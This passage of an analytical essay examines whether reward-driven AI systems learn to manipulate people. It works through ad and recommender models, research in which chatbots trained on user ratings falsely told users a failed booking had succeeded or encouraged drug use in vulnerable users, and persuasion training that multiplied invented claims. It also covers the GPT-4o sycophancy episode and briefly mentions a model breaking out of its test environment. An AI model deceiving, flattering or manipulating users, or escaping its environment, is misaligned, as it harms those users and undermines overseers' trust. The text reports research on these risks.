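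AlphaGo illustrates the benefits of acting, but after all its self-play it could still only play Go. Gwern gives strong reasons to expect tools to become agents, and weaker ones to expect a narrow agent to become general. An agent that can search the web, use other software and train on what it finds has more room to broaden than one that can only play a board game, but its makers decide how much of this to allow. Gwern also acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and take more computation to train.

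Drexler answers the argument about speed by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. A trading firm has to let software place orders within microseconds, but people can still decide what the firm should be trying to achieve, because that decision can wait while they compare several pieces of advice. Gwern argues, however, that people who rely on a system gradually lose the skill to check it and end up approving whatever it suggests. For example, an executive who gets good advice from a system for five years may read its next recommendation less carefully.

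The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Drexler counts agents with limited tasks as services, and he thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone prevents it. He also warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people might deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

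Both men can point to recent developments. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems with many components have become dominant and that most so-called agents carry out assigned tasks rather than pursue goals of their own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services. But *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying hard to make their models more agentic because customers want it. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

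Neither of them quite predicted how central a few general models would be. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one commenter objected that the field could have developed into modular services but instead has "three big labs with three big foundation models". The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, and that its copies did not plot or coordinate to achieve long-term goals. Agents have become far more capable since then.

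The home-automation system that Kasnesis and colleagues studied combines parts of both pictures. When a user asks for a new automation, the system first searches its catalog for a ready-made one. If it finds none, it plans a set of small agents and writes their code. This is a small version of Drexler's service that builds services. The agents can then act on their own, for example by switching on the lights when a door opens. But the parts that extend the system are general language models, and the code-writing worked best with the strongest of them.

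### How today's general systems came about

Several of the companies behind the leading general models set out to build general intelligence from the beginning, and the models did not grow out of spam filters, ad generators or voice assistants. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre names DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as founded specifically to develop AGI, and says that Meta, Microsoft and others adopted similar aims later. DeepMind's mission was "to solve intelligence", and then to use it to solve everything else.

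These laboratories relied most on the second route, reusing a method. They took an architecture from translation research and trained it to predict text of every kind, a task that rewards broad knowledge. The first route helps explain why that worked, because the training task kept rewarding new abilities for much longer than a product's score would have. But nobody was selling next-word prediction when OpenAI trained the first GPT models. The company chose the task because it expected the model to be useful for many other tasks.

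Developers then replaced the narrow systems in their products with general models, and have since given those models tools and more freedom to act. By this stage, commercial pressure was clearly making AI more general, because paying customers gave companies a reason to train larger models and connect them to more software.

Narrow products also paid for much of this. Google, which earned most of its revenue from advertising, bought DeepMind in 2014 and employed the researchers who introduced the transformer. Meta earned nearly all of its revenue from advertising when it trained Llama. Advertising profits have probably contributed more to general AI than anything ad software has learned.

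General models might have appeared even if no laboratory had aimed for AGI. By the late 2010s, Google had search, translation, speech recognition and advertising products that all depended on language, so it would eventually have had a good commercial reason to train one model for all of them. But someone would still have had to decide to train a broad model on broad data, at great expense. The spam filter would have been one of the products that used it.

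## When a measured goal rewards changing people

Step 3 of the argument claims that changing people can raise a product's score. Whether it can depends on what the score measures, how far into the future training counts results, and how easily the product can affect the people it deals with. An ad generator that sends two messages to one reader is enough to show this.

### Two messages to one reader

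The reader's state is everything about them that affects how they respond, such as their mood, beliefs and habits. The system's action is the message it sends. The score, which researchers usually call the reward, is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is the weight that training gives to the next step's score. It lies between 0 and 1 and applies again at each further step, so training tries to maximize the average of

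r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the score now, r₁ is the score one step later, and so on. If γ is 0, only the immediate click counts. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps later still counts for about 0.35.

Suppose an honest message gets a click with probability 0.10 and leaves the reader unchanged. A hooking message, such as an invitation to a prize draw with daily results, gets a click with probability 0.05. But half the time it makes the reader compulsive, and a compulsive reader clicks on an honest message with probability 0.30. If the second message is honest either way, the expected totals are:

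honest first: 0.10 + 0.10γ

hooking first: 0.05 + (½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.10)γ = 0.05 + 0.20γ

Hooking loses 0.05 clicks now and gains 0.10γ later, so it scores higher only when γ is above 0.5. A system trained on immediate clicks therefore sends the honest message. At γ = 0.9, hooking scores 0.23 and honesty scores 0.19. The threshold is lower if there are more messages, and it falls to one third if the reader stays compulsive and honest messages keep coming indefinitely.

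The extra clicks all come from the second message, which is honest. Someone who reviewed only that message would find nothing wrong with it.

A system can also learn to deceive readers without a long horizon. Suppose a different message falsely warns that the reader's account is about to close. The reader clicks on it with probability 0.15, but then stops trusting the sender and clicks on the next honest message with probability only 0.02. The total is 0.15 + 0.02γ, which is higher than the total for honesty whenever γ is below 0.625. A system trained on immediate clicks would therefore send the false warning, but one with a long enough horizon wouldn't. AdLlama could have learned this kind of deception but not the hooking kind, because its training scored each text only once.

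### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Clicks are rarely this easy to calculate, so researchers look for the incentive in the structure of the problem. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a causal diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the system's decision, through that variable, to the system's score. In the example, the path runs from the first message through the reader's state to the second click. If γ is 0, the second click doesn't count toward the score, so the path disappears.

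Under their definition, a system has an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from influencing that variable separately from everything else its action does. Suppose the ad generator could send the honest message and still have the hooking message's effect on the reader. Its total would be 0.10 + 0.20γ, which is higher than the total for honesty alone at any γ above 0. So the incentive to control the reader's state exists even at γ = 0.3, where the hooking message has a lower total than the honest one.

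The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show the relative strength of incentives, and that the designer must already know which arrows to draw. They illustrate the method with a recommender that shows political posts and might get more clicks by making users emotional, but they did not simulate one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that in nearly all leading recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, recommendations can affect users' interests and, through them, later clicks. These systems typically record what users recently clicked on, not why. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice out of interest and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more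 likely to click on an article about national politics. Because the system doesn't explicitly represent this interest, a designer who looks only at the recorded data could miss that articles can change it and thereby affect later clicks.

### What long-horizon recommenders learned in simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender influences people's opinions to get more engagement later. They tested for it with five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender showed each user 30 posts, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and scored one point for every click. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, the last click counted for about 97% as much as the first. The researchers also built in a rule, loosely based on experiments with social media users, that posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely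 to click on posts from their own side.

A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If seeing the right-wing post raises the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 44%, the extra clicks make up for that loss after eight left-wing posts.

The recommender learned with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run score of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The rule didn't apply to centrists, and the recommender showed them what they already preferred. It also used the polarizing strategy on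 partisan users it hadn't been trained on.

The recommender gained very little from manipulation. A crude alternative did about as well by picking sources at random for ten posts and then sticking with the one that had done best. Yet the recommender learned the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it. They had chosen Q-learning because it provably converges to the best strategy in a problem like this one. Large commercial systems use neural-network versions without that guarantee, so the simulation is better evidence of which strategy the incentive favors than of whether a real recommender would learn it.

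*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how users fare when a recommender changes their tastes. In the study, simulated users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please. The researchers measured engagement with the items each user chose. They then recalculated it using the user's original tastes, and again using the tastes the user would have developed by seeing random items.

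| What the recommender maximized | Engagement | By original tastes | By tastes after random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one and pushed users' tastes strongly toward one region. What users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. An engagement dashboard would have shown only the increase in engagement. The short-term recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less.

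Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they note that real settings may not have this property. Both simulations confirm that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy when one exists and is rewarded, but they can't show how often such strategies exist and are rewarded outside a simulation.

### How selection can restore the incentive

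Even when a system is trained only on immediate clicks, a second layer of selection can bring back the incentive to change people, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The shift in the title is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, for example when a recommender alters its users' interests. Such a shift isn't always bad, since a collision alarm also changes its later inputs by preventing crashes.

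One experiment tested learners on a game in which each one plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current score by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like sending the hooking message, since it gives up some score now for a higher score later. With γ at 0, a learner should ignore the later gain and defect, and under ordinary training the learners did.

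Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and at intervals the program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's own training still ignored the future. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better when the program compared them, so the program copied them.

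This happened even when the program compared learners after every round. According to the researchers, this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is already collecting the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ at 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

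In their news simulation, readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. The outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, presumably because less accurate ones couldn't exploit changes in readers' interests. The researchers had built these changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection increased them.

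Companies also run an outer loop when they use A/B tests, giving different versions of a product to random groups of users and keeping the one that does best. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, but the same mechanism applies. Suppose a company trains two ad generators on immediate clicks, and one of them, by an accident of its data, opens with the hooking message. Over two messages, that version averages 0.25 clicks per reader, versus 0.20 for the honest one. A test with about 1,200 readers per version would usually detect the difference. The company would then keep the hooking version, even though nobody intended to hook readers and the training never rewarded it.

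The result depends on how the company runs the test. The honest version would win if the company counted only clicks on the first message. It would also win if the company reassigned readers to a version at random for each message, because a reader made compulsive by one version would be just as likely to click on messages from the other. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar fix, moving learners between copies of the environment so that they couldn't benefit later from their own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

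Selection is also much less precise than training, because a company that compares four versions a year makes only a handful of choices, while training can make millions of small adjustments. But if each new version starts from the last winner, small changes can accumulate, and the engineers may see only that retention is rising.

### Russell's claim about social media

The best-known statement of step 3 comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which typically maximize clicks, "will, in pursuit of their long-term objective, learn to manipulate humans" so that people click more predictably. He adds that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggests that this may happen because people with more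 extreme political views tend to be easier to predict.

A feed can learn to raise its score by changing its users only if the score depends on something about them that can change and the feed is able to change it. Training also has to credit the later effect to the posts that caused it, and the system has to come across the strategy while it learns.

When a feed is scored on clicks, its score depends on users' tastes and habits. This creates an incentive to have users who predictably click. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a user who predictably ignores every post adds nothing to the score.

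Feeds can also affect users to some degree. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing what people saw online affected their moods, beliefs and preferences. Even a small effect on each user could add up to a worthwhile gain across a billion users, though this research doesn't establish that a feed can turn a moderate into an extremist.

Russell's phrase "long-term objective" fits some feeds better than others. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders have traditionally been built to satisfy users' current desires, though training them on long-term engagement was a growing trend by 2022. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning into its systems. Even a feed trained on immediate clicks could in effect acquire a long-term objective if the company chose between versions by how many users came back.

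Changing users is also a much harder strategy for the system to find than matching posts to their existing tastes. If a well-chosen post raises the click rate from 10% to 12%, a platform needs about 4,000 users in each of two groups to detect this reliably. If a post changes users so that their later click rate rises from 10% to 10.1%, the platform needs about 1.4 million in each group, and it has to work out which of the many posts they saw was responsible. The largest platforms have enough users for this, but a feed would probably still learn a lot about people's existing tastes before it learned anything about changing them.

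Users could become more predictable without the feed learning to manipulate them. The feed might show someone more of what they click on, and their interest might grow because they see it more often. Or people with varied tastes might get bored and leave, making the average user more predictable even though no individual has changed. Rising polarization among a platform's users is therefore weak evidence for Russell's explanation. He is right that some feeds have an incentive to make users more predictable, but his claim that they "will learn" to do so is too strong.

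### Remedies and their costs

Short horizons are the easiest remedy, and they remove the incentive to send the hooking message. They don't remove the incentive to send the false account warning, which raises the score immediately, and they may strengthen it because the loss of trust comes too late to count. They also prevent a product from learning anything whose benefits come later. A language app scored on today's enjoyment would have no incentive to teach grammar. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues also showed that selection can undo the effect of short horizons.

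A company could instead keep the long horizon and penalize the recommender for changing users. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that they describe as slight. The penalized recommender got less engagement than the short-term one, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. Its high sum of 16.05 is also less impressive than it looks, because it was trained on the three measures that make up the sum.

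Nobody can observe real users' tastes directly, so the researchers also tried estimating tastes from simulated users' past choices. The estimates were too high for the unpenalized recommender, giving it a sum of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but they ranked the recommenders correctly. To use this method, a designer has to assume how tastes lead to choices and decide which changes in taste are acceptable. The method may also penalize good changes, such as a reader discovering a love of opera. A penalty for any departure from someone's original tastes would reward a system for preventing them from changing.

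*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that ignores whatever the system gains through its effect on the user's state. In the two-message example, training would score the second click as if the reader were in the state the honest message leaves them in. Hooking then earns 0.05 + 0.10γ, which is less than honesty earns at every γ. The objective gives the system no incentive to make readers compulsive or to prevent them from changing.

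Farquhar and colleagues tried ignoring this path in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. Readers' interests drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, even when recommendations were random, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw. Ignoring the path is safe only if the system's accidental effects on people are mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

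Measurement is another problem, because no experiment can show a reader the hooking message and leave them exactly as the honest one would have. For effects more than one step ahead, designers need a good simulator or further assumptions, and they have to choose what the user's state would otherwise have been. The system may also take advantage of changes it had no incentive to cause. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot won't push a person into a river to clear a shortcut, but it takes the shortcut if the person falls in by accident. Likewise, the ad generator wouldn't try to make a reader compulsive, but it could still exploit one who already was.

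Everitt and colleagues suggest a simpler version, which rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separate, fixed model predicts the original user would make. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model becomes outdated. If someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, the recommender keeps catering to their old interests. Updating the model with recent clicks fixes this, but those clicks also reflect the recommender's influence.

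All of these remedies require deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people who judge the same outcome differently before and after an AI has influenced them. For example, someone might object beforehand to becoming a compulsive reader, but afterwards be glad of every message. The paper compares eight plausible objectives and concludes that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

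### From an incentive to a learned behavior

To tell whether a recommender acts on an incentive to change people or only has one, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect what people later want. If the real recommender ever recommends something different from the one trained in that world, it is exploiting user tampering. The ad generator trained in that world would always be honest, so a hooking message from the real one would show that it was exploiting user tampering. Researchers can build such a world for simulated users but not for real ones.

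Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on manipulation gives one reason a system may fail to act on an incentive, among others: it settles on a strategy that is good but not the best. Suppose a reader becomes compulsive only after three hooking messages in a row, and the system tries a hooking message 10% of the time while learning. It will send three in a row in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts. The rest of the time, hooking just loses clicks, so the system may stop doing it before it ever gets the benefit.

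General ability could change this. A language model has been trained on text about slot machines, cliffhangers and confidence tricks, so it might try the whole sequence without first finding it by chance. It would have the same incentive as a simpler system but would be more likely to find a way to act on it. This is one reason to test language models directly.

The incentive also has to reach the system. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive, however people describe it, changes nothing unless it enters the agent's decision problem. A company may earn more from compulsive readers, but an ad generator trained and selected only on immediate clicks gets no signal about those extra earnings.

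## What experiments and deployed systems show about manipulation

Researchers can test whether a system acts on an incentive to manipulate people by training it on their responses and examining what it does. Several groups have done this with language models since 2024, nearly always using other language models to simulate the people. Most evidence about real users comes from deployed products, and outsiders rarely know exactly what a company rewarded in training.

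### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general model that had already been safety-trained. The model chatted with thousands of simulated users, and a second language model rated each conversation as the user might. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

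In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The original model had done very little of this, and the change took only a few rounds of training.

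Every user in these first runs rewarded the harmful reply, which is unrealistic for conversations about addiction. The researchers therefore also trained chatbots on a mixed population, in which most users preferred sound advice. The chatbot received a short background on each user, which implied that the minority who rewarded encouragement were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the background didn't say that these users were gullible.

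Some invented numbers show why training favors this. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of independent users and 20% of dependent ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are dependent, the average rates are:

sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.690

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.116

encouragement for dependent users only: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.704

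A model that can tell the two groups apart gets an extra 1.4 thumbs-ups per 100 conversations by treating the dependent users badly. Without that ability, it does best by giving everyone sound advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers then had another language model remove conversations with harmful replies before training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch. In the conversations about harmful habits, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot could still learn to encourage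 those habits from the borderline examples that remained.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often found no change in the trained models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. At that rate, a test with 100 typical users would include about two people whom the chatbot treated differently.

The experiments don't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's background. Some of the reasoning included plans to mislead people for their own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its reply.

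Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly. Their results therefore apply to manipulation that is rewarded immediately, like the false account warning in the two-message example. They are not evidence that a model will learn to manipulate people now for later gain.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. They reply, plausibly, that the method needs only a small minority of real people to behave this way. It is still unknown how many such people there are and how easily a model could recognize them from ordinary messages.

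### When larger models did better and worse

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (−1 would mean that exploitation fell with every increase in size). In the other two settings, where users asked about politics or about trying something harmful for the first time, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.81.

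The researchers traced the difference to the information the model received. The therapy chatbot had instructions to act as a therapist and an explicit description of the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded to these with more caution. In the setting about first-time choices, the model was a friendly assistant and had to recognize from the writing style that a user wanted validation, which larger models did better. When the researchers gave this assistant the therapist role, the link between size and exploitation disappeared. When they also described the users as vulnerable and removed the writing-style clue, the results came close to those in the therapy setting.

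Safety training offered some protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size exploited them very little. The training method probably also helped limit exploitation. It compares five replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones, so the model can learn only from behavior it already produces fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations from a much larger pool, so one rare harmful reply could have more influence.

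Testing the models before training would not have identified the risky ones. Three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measured exploitation in the therapy setting, but after training the 4-billion-parameter model showed more exploitation than two smaller models. These simulations don't support a general rule that more capable models manipulate either more or less.

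### Training to win customers and voters

An ad generator has to beat other ads. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models are trained for this kind of competition. Two general-purpose models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

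The table gives the results for that variant. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked whether the texts misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
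| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although the models were told to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. But most texts still passed the check after training. The paper's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

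Deception can't explain most of the improvement in sales, assuming GPT-4o caught most of the misleading pitches. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points, while the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, disinformation could account for up to 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain.

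The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and other demographics instead of with short biographies, training still raised win rates. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

The researchers also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The gain in appeal therefore carried over from simulated buyers to real people. The test doesn't show that false claims caused the gain, and the participants didn't have to keep or use the products. Real customers can return a watch case that was falsely described as silicone and warn others about the seller.

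### Training to persuade a jury

False claims increased much more in an experiment by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), described in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases heard at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to count. The prosecutor had three rounds to persuade a juror, played by another language model, and its score depended almost entirely on how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose.

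With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It also increased the number of invented claims from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a killing during an 1804 ghost scare, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The trained models also invented more claims when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not been trained for.

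When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether these invented claims were true, the models answered wrongly more often the longer they had been trained, and more often in the middle of an argument than outside it. Training had apparently made them worse at distinguishing the evidence from their own additions, so not all of the inventions were lies in the usual sense. The effect on a juror is the same, but the distinction matters for whether step 4 requires a system that plans to deceive.

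Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the score didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Listing forbidden tactics in the instructions helped at first, but during training the models went back to using them, sometimes after writing reasoning that identified them as forbidden. After extra training in spotting fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly, but they used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before.

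The most effective remedy was to subtract points from a model's score for each forbidden type of tactic it used, which cut the average number of those types by more than half. The models also improved much less at persuasion, with gains of 26% and 27%. First training the models on honest examples from a stronger model gave better results on both measures. A company could do the same, but it would give up some of the persuasion it was paying for.

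Such training doesn't always increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning in favor of a business raised the rate of deception by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, which may partly explain why their result was different, but the two setups also differ in many other ways.

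### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem reached real users through an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

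The weights can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

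By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This update is the best evidence from a deployed product that rewarding approval can change how a system treats people, but it isn't a clean experiment because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish measurements of how much the ratings contributed or how the update affected users' beliefs.

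In an earlier statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Focusing on longer-term feedback might have discouraged flattery that soon annoys people, but it could also have rewarded making them dependent on the chatbot. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, the incentive is clear, but the intent is unclear because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model planned to influence anyone.

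### What feeds do to their users

Social media feeds are narrow products that researchers have studied with real users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for about 800 American users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the posts the ranking chose made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts it chose.

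*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) tested whether this kind of ranking changes people over a longer period. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political polarization, knowledge and other main attitudes didn't differ significantly from those of users who kept the usual feed.

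The two results are compatible. Milli and colleagues asked people how particular posts made them feel, and momentary anger need not become a lasting opinion. The election experiment measured attitudes after three months, when people were also hearing about politics from television, friends and other sources.

The second result counts against the idea that ranking was strongly polarizing users month by month. It can't rule out slower effects, because the participants had already used ranked feeds for years and most of the people around them kept using them. Meta was also taking emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed was probably less inflammatory than normal.

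Neither study tested a feed that had learned to change its users so that they would engage more later. Twitter's ranking could have promoted angry posts just because people already clicked on them.

Feeds trained by reinforcement learning are now in use, and the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that recommends videos. In live tests, watch time rose by 0.54% when the feed was trained with a reward model and by 0.61% when it was trained directly on users' reactions. The report's reason for preferring real reactions is that a system can exploit a reward model's mistakes. But real reactions also depend on how the feed has changed its users, and a fixed reward model like AdLlama's ignores those changes. Training on real reactions may therefore prevent that exploitation but create the incentive described in step 3. The published results cover time spent and views, which can't reveal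 a change in attitudes.

### How far AI can change minds

An AI can change someone's mind without manipulating them, by giving them good reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest measurement of AI persuasion so far. Its three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. On average, talking to a model that argued for a position raised people's agreement with that position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would raise it by 15.9 points.

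Extra training for persuasion made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. In one training method, which resembled AdLlama's, a reward model predicted how persuasive each possible reply would be, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score.

The most persuasive models worked mainly by giving people a lot of information. This looks like persuasion by argument, since people knew they were in a discussion and could weigh what they read. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A person who accepts a false statistic that they can't check has changed their mind for a bad reason, without knowing it. The measured effect therefore mixes the two kinds of influence, and the average doesn't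 show how much of each is present.

The conditions also favored persuasion, because the participants were paid to hold a conversation about politics, while most people look at an ad for only a second or two.

AI can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), 14,779 UK adults each talked with a frontier model about one of eight causes. The conversations had sizable effects on political actions, including signing a real petition with a name and email address.

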